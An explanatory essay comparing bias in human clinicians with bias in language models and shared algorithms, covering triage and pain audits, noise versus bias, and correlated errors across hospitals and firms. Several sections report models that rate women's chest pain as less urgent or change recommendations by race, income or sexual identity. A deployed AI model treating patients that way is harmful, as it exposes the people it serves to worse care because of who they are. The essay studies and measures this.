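The second study, from 2019, examined an algorithm that US health systems used to find the sickest patients and offer them extra help. The algorithm used health spending to measure sickness. Because the country spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm rated the Black patients as lower risk. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received extra help.

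Mullainathan argues that the algorithm's bias was easier to find than the employers' bias and much easier to correct. His team and the manufacturer each built a prototype without the bias, and many health systems accepted the team's offer of free help building a fairer algorithm. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for employers. The résumé study showed bias on average but did not identify the firms at fault, and training people to overcome implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best.

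This is good evidence that one biased algorithm was easier to correct than many biased employers. It isn't evidence that the algorithm was less biased than people, because bias in interview calls and bias in places in a care programme can't be measured on the same scale. Mullainathan also doesn't claim that being less biased than people is enough. He thinks algorithms can reduce discrimination given "proper regulation", which would include stored records of the data behind each algorithm and an agency with trained auditors. In 2019, he wrote that the United States had neither.

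### Bias in human triage

Records from millions of visits support the premise that people are biased, at least about race. In the Californian data, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients after adjusting for other differences in the records. If nurses under-triaged 3.2% of White patients, they would under-triage about 3.8% of Black patients, or six more in every 1,000. Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women.

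Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, studied 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Among patients with the same main symptoms, Black and Hispanic patients tended to receive less urgent ratings than White patients, yet doctors then did more work to evaluate them. The extra work is hard to explain if these patients were simply less ill. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* also found that Black patients had lower odds of an urgent rating than White patients.

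The evidence on sex is less consistent. Women in the Californian study had a 19% lower risk of under-triage than men. But Young and Matthews cite research in which staff under-triaged women with serious heart problems compared with men who had equivalent symptoms. This conflict may arise partly because Sax and colleagues judged triage ratings by the care patients later received. If doctors also missed a woman's heart attack, she would not get the critical treatment that marks a rating as too low.

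Pain treatment shows a clearer gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. A model could therefore be less biased than people in prescribing opioids and more biased in triage, or the reverse.

### Bias in language models

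In *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues (2025) published one of the largest audits of medical bias in language models. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed only the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

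UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

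These results show that the models respond to a patient's background, but not how often. UCSF says the recommendations change "often", while Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers work, says "occasionally". With 1.7 million answers, even a rare change can be statistically significant.

The size of the effect also varies between studies. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive illness, each in 34 versions. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 50% higher for a Black transgender woman than for a patient with no stated background, and 63% higher for a homeless Black patient. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of patients with no stated background, 50% higher odds would mean recommending one for about 27% of Black transgender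 women, far less than a sixfold difference.

The direction of the bias matters too. Nurses tended to rate Black patients as less urgent, whereas the models in Omar's study more often sent them to urgent care. That may protect a patient whose illness a nurse would have underestimated, but it can also lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure. Calling the models more or less biased than nurses would hide that they make a different kind of error.

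### Separating bias from noise

In EQUITRIAGE, the triage audit by Young and Matthews, some of the rating changes that followed a swap of sex and first name may have been noise. A "blind" test, which removed each patient's name, age and sex, gives a rough idea of how many. Without those details, the two versions of a case should read the same, so nearly all the remaining changes should be noise.

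The net lean in the table, calculated from the published rates, is the share of cases where the model rated the woman less urgent minus the share where it rated the man less urgent.

| Model | Rating changed with sex and name | Net lean, in percentage points | Rating changed in the blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 4.4 against women | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.7 against women | 0.5% |
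| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 0.5 against women | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.5 against men | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 1.8 against men | 63.5% |

Nemotron changed its rating more often when the two versions were the same than when they differed, so its 43.8% is probably mostly noise. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to treat any rate above 5% as more than chance. That threshold is far too low for a model this unstable. (Removing the age may itself have made some models less stable, so the blind test is only a rough guide to noise.)

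DeepSeek's bias against women is much better supported. Its rating changed about as often in both tests, but its two-to-one lean against women disappeared in the blind test. The difference was largest for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 changes and the man in 10. A nurse who gave steady ratings but rated women with chest pain as less urgent in this way would harm most patients less than Nemotron would, but would do more harm to women having heart attacks.

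Other audits have found little or no bias. In the ChatGPT Health study, the patient's race and sex had no significant effect, although TechBriefly (2026) notes that the confidence intervals did not rule out clinically meaningful differences. Aljohani and colleagues audited ten open models and found that sensitivity to a patient's background varied widely, and that neither larger size nor medical training reliably reduced it. Several of the larger or medical models were more likely to move a child by two or more triage levels.

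In their pain study, published in November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations. They varied each patient's race, using four races, and sex, stating these directly in some versions and indicating them only through a name in others. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main test showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Differences in the models' pain ratings were also reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale.

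The results for opioids are less reassuring. In the first part of the study, which covered four models, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They could therefore have missed a gap as large as the 11-point one between men and women in the hospital study.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration. Two hospitals with unbiased models could therefore treat the same patient in opposite ways, which is the kind of variation that supporters of models criticise in people.

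### Why human and model figures don't match up

Almost all of these audits change one feature of a patient and compare the model's decisions before and after the change. The figures for human triage compare different patients. Researchers can adjust for age, symptoms and vital signs, but a record rarely shows how ill someone looked or how clearly they described their symptoms. If Black patients in the Californian study differed from White patients in ways the records omit, the 18.5% could be too high or too low as a measure of nurses' bias.

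The two figures also count different things. DeepSeek's net lean of 4.4 percentage points counts changes of rating, whether or not the patient was harmed, while the Californian figure counts ratings that the patient's later care showed to be too low. We can't convert one into the other without knowing which of DeepSeek's changed ratings were wrong.

Press releases can make the comparison look simpler than it is. Mass General Brigham announced that a generative AI model showed no racial or sex differences in its opioid recommendations for 40 pain cases. It presented this result alongside earlier studies in which doctors undertreated Black patients' pain, but those doctors had treated different patients under different conditions.

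Some experiments come close to a fair comparison but don't test people for the same bias. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* used 45 triage vignettes and repeated the test with "White" or "Black" added to each. It describes this second step only for GPT-4, so it provides no human figure to compare with the model's response to race.

### Studies that gave people and models the same cases

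A direct test of whether models are less biased than people needs both to judge the same cases, with the same details changed. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) came close in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* by reusing 19 vignettes that other researchers had already tested on clinicians. Those researchers had written the vignettes so that the patient's race, sex or social status should not affect the correct care. In May 2023, Kim's team entered each vignette into ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, changing these features.

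On some cases, the chatbots looked more biased than the clinicians:

| Case | Clinicians | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible heart disease | "Very likely" from 43 of 108 who saw a Black man and 33 of 112 who saw a White man | Likely for both men and for White women, unlikely for Black women and all Hispanic patients |
| Possible lupus, an immune disease | Between 78% and 89% diagnosed it, depending on race and sex | Diagnosed it in all four groups |
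| Severe acne | 43% suggested isotretinoin for a man and about 24% for a woman | Recommended it first for the man only |

In another heart case, ChatGPT-4 recommended clot-dissolving drugs only for the White man. The clinicians were almost evenly divided on whether to recommend them, for both Black and White men.

These results are weak evidence about which side was more biased, because Kim and colleagues saved only the first answer to each version. Consider a model that recommends the clot drugs 52% of the time for a Black man and 48% of the time for a White man. That is a small difference, but on a single try the model would give the two men different answers half the time. The clinicians' figures come from large groups, which average out this noise. Running each version 50 times would have made the two sides much easier to compare. (The acne case also has a possible medical explanation,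 since isotretinoin causes birth defects.)

A comparison of treatment recommendations for depression favours the models. *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making* describes a study that compared ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4's answers to written cases with those of French physicians. The physicians tended to recommend drugs and psychotherapy for upper-class patients but only drugs for lower-class ones. Neither model's recommendations differed significantly between blue-collar and white-collar workers.

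For severe depression, ChatGPT-4 always recommended the combination of treatments that guidelines advise, so its recommendations did not differ by class. Giving everyone the right treatment is the most convincing way for a model to be less biased than people. It is also easiest in cases like these, where a model can follow clear guidelines. The hard cases in triage are those where the guidelines leave room for judgement.

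Bias in people can be hard to measure. According to the review *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, experiments that varied the patient's identity in a case have had mixed results. In one, 321 psychiatrists diagnosed depression at similar rates whatever the patient's race and sex. In another, 524 clinicians were less likely to recommend a contraceptive coil to poorer White women than to richer ones. Clinicians who know they are in a study may also take more care than they would on a busy shift, which would make them look less biased than they are.

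Actors can reduce this problem. The palliative care audit describes an experiment in which actors played patients with cancer pain and visited doctors who did not know which patients were actors. Doctors with more implicit racial bias prescribed opioids less often to the Black actors and more often to the White ones. The method is similar to sending invented résumés to employers, and researchers could give a model the same cases in writing.

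In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed fifty US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. The doctors answered questions about triage and treatment, then reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice. A hospital that plans to keep its doctors could use this design to test whether the advice widens or narrows the gap in how they treat the two patients. But with about 25 doctors for each video, a difference on any one yes-or-no question would have to reach about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant.

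A better study could be modest in size. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference, researchers need about 400 ratings of each version. Forty nurses rating 20 cases each would supply these 800 ratings, though the researchers would need somewhat more to allow for differences between nurses. Each nurse would see only one version of a patient, and a few cases would come up twice to measure noise. The model would rate the same cases.

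### A model trained on nurses' ratings

Another approach is to train a model to imitate nurses and then test the model for bias. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a model on triage records from a hospital in Bordeaux. They then gave it a male and a female version of each of 72,444 records it had not seen.

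The copy rated 8.4% of patients differently when their sex changed. Overall, it was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the less urgent rating to the woman than to the man. When the researchers repeated the experiment with records from Boston, the difference was 2.2 points.

The model most likely learned the difference from the ratings. The pattern also varied with whether the nurse and patient were of the same sex, which suggests that it reflects something in the records. But the model had been trained on a great deal of other text before the triage notes, and some of the bias may have come from that text. Changing only the wording of the notes also made ratings more urgent on balance, whether the change was from male to female or from female to male, so the editing itself affected the result. Guerra-Adames and colleagues say that their method generates hypotheses and does not establish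 how nurses behave at the bedside.

If the copy is roughly faithful, it gives a human figure on the same scale as EQUITRIAGE, which also used Boston records. The copy leaned against women by 2.2 points, compared with 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemini. The other three models had almost no lean or leaned against men. Young and Matthews describe their results as much larger than an earlier figure from the French group, but they were comparing ratios with percentage points. On a common scale, four of their five models leaned less against women than the copy did. The two projects sampled different patients, so this comparison supports running the direct test but can't replace it.

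The French study also shows a limit to the argument. A model trained on nurses' triage decisions will tend to be about as biased as the nurses, and it can only be less biased if somebody removes the bias it has learned.

### Correcting a language model

Guerra-Adames and colleagues eliminated the difference by retraining the model on records that didn't mention the patient's sex. This supports Mullainathan, since a hospital can hide a patient's sex from a model but not from a nurse. However, a model that isn't given the patient's sex must rate both versions the same, so the result doesn't show that women now receive the ratings they need. If nurses underestimated symptoms that are more common in women, the retrained model may do so too.

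Other corrections have been less predictable. Young and Matthews told their five models to judge only by clinical severity and ignore demographics. The instruction reduced Gemini's lean against women from 1.7 points to about 0.6, with no loss of accuracy, but did almost nothing for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1-Nano, which had barely leaned either way, began changing its rating in 38.1% of cases and leaned about 4 points against men.

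Removing the name, age and sex eliminated DeepSeek's bias, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.535 to 0.446, probably in part because age is useful in triage. According to UCSF, different prompts reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases in Omar's study. Aljohani and colleagues had more success with further training, which cut the share of changed ratings in their small model by two-thirds.

The health-care algorithm had a single fault that its makers could identify: it used spending to measure sickness. The language models had no equally obvious fault. Their developers can still test a correction within days, far faster than a profession can change its habits. But the correction that helped one model made another worse, so a hospital can't assume a model's bias is fixable until someone has fixed it and measured the result.

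### Better on average, worse for some patients

A model can also reduce the average difference between men and women while harming a particular group of women. In this invented example, 800 patients have an emergency:

| Patients | Missed by nurses | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 men | 40 (10%) | 36 (9%) |
| 300 women under 65 | 48 (16%) | 18 (6%) |
| 100 women aged 65 or over | 16 (16%) | 22 (22%) |
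| All 400 women | 64 (16%) | 40 (10%) |

The gap between women and men falls from six percentage points to one, and the model misses 28 fewer emergencies in total. But it misses six more among older women, who were already worse off than men.

Real models show similar patterns. When Gemini's rating changed with the patient's sex, the change disadvantaged men slightly more often than women among patients under 45. Among patients aged 65 or over, it disadvantaged women about twice as often as men. In human care for heart attacks, the difference in deaths between women and men is largest among the young. Deaths and triage ratings are different measures, but a hospital that replaced its nurses with Gemini might help younger women at the expense of older ones.

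The size of a sex bias can also depend on race. DeepSeek's changes went against women in every racial group that Young and Matthews examined, but the ratio was 2.8 to 1 for Hispanic patients and 1.9 to 1 for Black patients. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave models 12 versions of each triage case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories, and also found larger differences between the sexes in some racial groups than in others. A test of sex alone would average these differences.

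Someone who wants to save the most patients could reasonably accept the model in the example because it misses fewer emergencies overall. That argument depends on the total benefit, not on the model being less biased. An older woman could fairly reply that the nurses' bias against women is a poor reason to give her a system that treats her worse than they did.

A stricter version of the argument would require the model to reduce bias on average without making any group worse off. This is a better rule, but researchers have to name the groups before the test. If they check 20 groups that the model treats no worse than nurses do, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears worse off. They also need enough patients in each group, but some groups, such as older Hispanic women with chest pain, may be rare in any one hospital's records.

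If a group does turn out to be worse off, the hospital could use different methods for different patients. It could use the model for younger patients and, for older women, act on the nurse's rating or the model's, whichever is more urgent. This would miss no more emergencies among older women than the nurses miss now, but it would raise more false alarms.

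## The case that equal bias does more harm when many rely on one model

Critics of shared algorithms argue that patients are worse off when every hospital installs the same biased model, even if the average bias stays the same. Patients seem to be no worse off when a single hospital replaces a biased nurse with an equally biased model, but the critics have two concerns about widespread use, scale and correlation.

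A model's wider reach adds harm by itself only when the model makes decisions that nobody made before, as ChatGPT Health may do for people at home. A model that underrates chest pain in women could affect millions of patients, while a nurse with the same bias affects the few thousand she sees in a year. But the model would also replace thousands of nurses, and if they were equally biased on average, about as many women would have their pain underrated as before.

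Correlation means that different hospitals fail the same patients, so a second hospital is less likely to correct the first one's mistake.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose 100 hospitals each see a patient with the same unusual signs of a heart attack, and each hospital has a 5% chance of missing it. The expected number of misses is 5, whether the errors are independent or identical. If they are independent, the actual number will usually be between 1 and 9, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If all the hospitals use one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 95% chance that no hospital misses the heart attack and a 5% chance that all 100 do, so the standard deviation is 21.8.

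Most real cases lie between these extremes. If each of n hospitals makes errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two hospitals' errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n].

Adding hospitals shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so no number of hospitals can average away the errors they share. With a 5% miss rate, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which gives these results:

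| Correlation between hospitals' errors | Standard deviation of misses among 100 hospitals | Chance that two hospitals both miss the same patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 21.8 | 5% |

When a patient tries three hospitals that each have a 5% chance of missing her illness, the chance that all three miss it is 0.0125% if their errors are independent and 5% if they are identical.

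Across 10,000 such patients, the three hospitals make about 1,500 misses in total, whether their errors are independent or identical. With independent errors, 1,426 patients experience at least one miss, but only one or two experience three. With identical errors, 500 patients experience three misses each and the other 9,500 experience none.

Which outcome is worse depends on how misses cause harm. If every miss causes an hour's delay, the total is 1,500 hours in both cases, and identical errors affect fewer people. If patients die only when nobody recognises their illness, identical errors kill 500 people instead of one or two. So equal bias does more harm under a shared model only when repeated failures harm one person more than the same number of failures spread among several people. This is often true of missed diagnoses and rejected job applications.

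### People make the same mistakes too

The figure of 0.0125% is too favorable to people, because human errors are not independent. Nurses learn from similar textbooks and can share prejudices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research in which hiring managers tended to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. An applicant with an accent may therefore meet the same prejudice at one firm after another.

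Some cases are also hard for everyone. Suppose hospitals miss 41% of hard cases and 1% of easy ones, and that one case in ten is hard. The average miss rate is still 5%, but three unconnected hospitals would all miss the same patient 0.69% of the time. Giving all three the same model would raise that to 5%, which is about seven times as high. If every case were equally hard, the increase would be 400 times.

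Engineers found a similar pattern in software. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

People can fail together more than models do. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared several skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists on the same dataset. In both groups, members were all correct or all wrong on the same case more often than chance would predict, and the pattern was stronger among the dermatologists. But the models in this comparison were different from one another. If every clinic used the same one, the clinics' errors would be almost perfectly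 correlated.

Human prejudice also varies from place to place, which gives people some protection. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. The other firms were therefore less than a third as biased, on average, as the worst firms, so an applicant rejected by one of those had a better chance elsewhere. A shared algorithm with the same average bias would help people who apply to the worst firms and hurt people who apply to the rest.

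The comparison that counts is therefore between the correlation among models and the correlation among the people they would replace.

### Creel and Hellman on systematic exclusion

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave the best-known moral argument against shared algorithms. They first argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant because of a quirk in its training data has mainly hurt its own business, and the applicant can try another employer.

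If most employers use that software, the applicant loses access to a whole sector of work. Exclusion on this scale can seriously restrict someone's life, so it needs a justification, and a quirk in the data isn't one. Creel and Hellman add that severe exclusion may be unjustified even when the rule behind it serves employers well.

The argument applies even if the excluded people don't share a race or sex. Software can have equal error rates for every group and still reject the same individuals everywhere it is used. Having several suppliers wouldn't necessarily help, because algorithms trained on the same data may reject the same people.

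Creel and Hellman want to break up the pattern rather than remove every arbitrary feature. One method is to keep several models of similar accuracy and choose one at random for each decision. If one model overlooks the best-qualified applicant and another overlooks the tenth-best, both applicants get a chance somewhere, with little or no loss of accuracy.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to judge how serious the problem is in a given case. It draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it controls access more strictly. By this measure, a triage model used by every hospital is a less severe bottleneck if any nurse can overrule it than if its rating is final.

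### How a better algorithm can lower overall quality

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm doesn't always improve decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own managers or an algorithm available to both. The two firms' managers make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the managers and that both firms will choose, but that leaves them with worse employees on average than if neither had used it.

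A small example shows how this works. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A firm's managers rank the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Under a standard model of noisy rankings (the Mallows model, in which each reversed pair makes a ranking less likely), the average value of the person a firm hires is:

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own managers | Rival uses the algorithm |
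|---|---|---|
| Its own managers | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

A firm gets a better employee by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each averages 2.236, less than the 2.241 they would average if both relied on their managers. The firm that hires second takes the runner-up from the same list, which may be wrong, whereas its own managers would have judged the candidates independently.

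The loss in this example is only about 0.25%, and Hedden and Raghavan also call the gap in the original paper modest. So the theorem shows that a more accurate shared algorithm can lower overall quality, but not that the loss will be large.

It also depends on firms competing for the same people, which hospitals sorting their own patients don't do. A closer medical parallel is an intensive care unit with two free beds. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a committee making two hires should, under one of their conditions, make a new ranking of the remaining candidates before the second hire. By the same reasoning, the unit might do better to have a second doctor choose the second patient than to take the next name on the first doctor's list.

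### Do shared components produce shared failures?

Companies rarely use exactly the same system, but they often build different systems from the same data or the same underlying model. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether this leads those systems to fail the same people. They measured it with a ratio:

observed rate at which every system fails a person ÷ rate expected from independent errors.

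A ratio of 1 means the systems fail together no more often than they would by chance. In the earlier example of hard and easy cases, the ratio would be about 55 for three unconnected hospitals (0.69% ÷ 0.0125%) and 400 for three hospitals with identical errors.

In their first set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models to make several predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. The data included German credit records and a US census survey. The researchers compared models that learned the different tasks from the same individuals with models that learned them from different individuals drawn from the same population.

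With some exceptions, training on the same individuals made the models fail the same people more often. The error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this effect.

The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups. In the census data, the ratio stayed near 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals. An audit that only compares Black and White patients, for example, could therefore miss that several systems repeatedly fail the same people.

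The second set of experiments used foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. For text, the systems that changed the shared model least failed together the most, as Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. But for photographs of faces, the systems trained without a foundation model failed together the most, contrary to their prediction. Shared components can therefore cause shared failures, but how developers adapt a model also matters, so researchers have to measure shared failures rather than infer them from a list of suppliers.

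### How alike different language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors in language models, covering more than 350 models and multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched about a third of the time on the first and 13% on the second.

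Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. But some pairs with no known connection were also almost identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is.

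More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. They did not establish why. Developers may be converging on similar data and methods. Another possibility, which they raise as a limitation of their measure, is that some wrong answers are closer to being right and better models are more likely to choose them.

Suppose a question has three wrong answers, one of them tempting. When an accurate model errs, it picks the tempting answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Two such models would give the same wrong answer on 66% of the questions they both miss, even if their developers had nothing in common. Two weak models that guess at random would do so on 33%.

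Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards to see how much of the correlation came from the questions. They used a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

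This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method can't detect errors that all the models share. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, since any question that all of them missed counted as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. On the more varied leaderboard, the models also fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families more closely than their skills, so the researchers concluded that some monoculture exists there.

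They advise researchers to decide in advance how much agreement to expect from unconnected models, and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. For a hospital, an obvious baseline is the agreement among nurses who rate the same cases. Jo and colleagues accept that human baselines are useful for such comparisons, but note that someone still has to choose which people to include.

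Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants, using 20 models to rate real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at any firm. When the firms used randomly assigned models, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms had used one model, 75% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors.

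In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job. Firms that all used the same randomly chosen model hired the fewest highly rated applicants of any arrangement with language models. But firms did best when they used the latest models, which were more accurate and also more alike than randomly chosen ones, so greater accuracy can outweigh a loss of diversity. Applicants who got jobs under a single model were also more likely to get one they wanted, because they could choose among offers from several firms.

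### The reply from Hedden and Raghavan

Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 theorem, now argues with the philosopher Brian Hedden that shared algorithms are less of a problem than critics suppose. Their main reply to the charge of exclusion is that it ignores the number of places available. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Firms that share one can all reject the same person only if it ranks that person near the bottom, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice.

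Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result changes if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Several algorithms then give each person more chances to pass than one does, so fewer people end up without a job. But they argue that this assumes diverse algorithms create extra jobs, which is implausible in a labour market.

Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out, and critics worry that it will more often be a whole group. A single algorithm might rank every member of a group at the bottom, while 90 different algorithms are unlikely to share such an extreme bias. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can also lose when algorithms differ. For example, someone whom every algorithm ranks second will get no job if each firm hires a different favourite. Sharing one algorithm is riskier for groups if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, and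 safer if none is.

They also reject the claim that a shared algorithm must leave out the same people every year. Suppose one firm ranks three applicants as Ann, Ben, Cleo and another ranks them as Cleo, Ben, Ann. Ben gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, he still gets none. If the firms shared one ranking, a change in who came last would change who got no job.

A shared system may also be easier to audit, because an investigator can trace every outcome to one ranking instead of separating the effects of many rankings and the order in which firms hired. The developer can then correct a fault for every firm at once, though a bad correction would spread just as quickly.

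Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of information is a stronger objection. When firms judge candidates separately, they together know more than any one of them does. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate.

Shared systems can also stop learning. If one algorithm underrates a type of candidate and every firm follows it, nobody hires such candidates or discovers the mistake. Firms using separate algorithms have more chances to hire them and discover it. Hedden and Raghavan confirm this in simulations and consider it perhaps the most compelling objection.

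They propose solving both problems by combining the separate algorithms into one. In the hiring simulation, a shared system that averaged all the firms' estimates did slightly better than the firms separately, because every decision used all the information. They doubt this is always practical, since asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Combining language models is much easier, and it helps. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found that pooling the diagnoses of three models, all now old, raised accuracy from 59.0% for a single model to 75.3%. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that a clinical system called Doctorina gave the wrong main diagnosis in 27 cases, and that at least one general-purpose language model was right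 in 19 of them. Better pooling could have corrected at most those 19 errors, because nobody would have known in advance which model to believe.

Combining several models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which five language models each wrote a version of the same program and a majority vote decided the output. The vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. Researchers are trying to train accurate predictors that share fewer errors, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits of doing so.

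### Applying the hiring argument to kidneys and urgency ratings

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work, so what follows applies an argument about hiring to decisions they did not analyse.

Kidneys are the closer match because their supply is limited. If 100 patients need a transplant and 25 kidneys are available, 75 patients will go without whether the hospitals share one model or use different ones, but sharing a model changes which 75. Because models answered so uniformly in the kidney experiments, a type of patient whom the shared model ranked low could be passed over at every hospital, while human teams would sometimes choose differently.

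Some philosophers think fairness requires giving people with equal claims an equal chance, and a shared algorithm may give one person no chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants differ in merit, so their claims aren't equal. That reply is weaker for decisions like allocating kidneys, where two patients may have equal need and be equally likely to benefit. On the equal-chance view, a model that always picks the same patient treats the other unfairly, even though the number of transplants is unchanged, and a lottery between them would remove the unfairness.

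If a shared model never gave kidneys to patients over 75, doctors would also have no new cases from which to learn how well such patients do after a transplant, so the model's low estimate of their prospects could stay wrong for years.

The old race-adjusted formula for kidney function shows both sides of the argument. So many US hospitals used it that a Black patient could not easily avoid it by going elsewhere. But once the transplant authorities recognised the fault, they could bar the formula nationwide with one rule.

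Urgency ratings are closer to a threshold, because any number of patients can be level 2. When a model wrongly puts a woman with a heart attack at level 3, no other patient necessarily gains a place. Hedden and Raghavan's main reply therefore doesn't apply here, but they concede a point that does: a patient who can get several independent ratings is more likely to receive the right one at least once.

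Two facts about emergency care complicate this. First, staff in a crowded department can't see all the level 2 patients at once, so moving one person up the queue delays somebody else, just as it would if supply were fixed. Second, most people with an emergency go to only one hospital. Their second chance usually comes from the doctor who examines them after triage, so it matters more how closely the model's errors correlate with that doctor's than how closely errors correlate between hospitals. If the doctor consults the same model or defers to its rating, the patient may lose that second chance.

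### What a baseline should report

An average error rate doesn't show which failures are shared or how bad the worst case is, so a comparison between people and models should report those too.

Amoei and colleagues propose a way to measure shared failures before a hospital adopts a model. A clinician and the model assess the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, about half as many.

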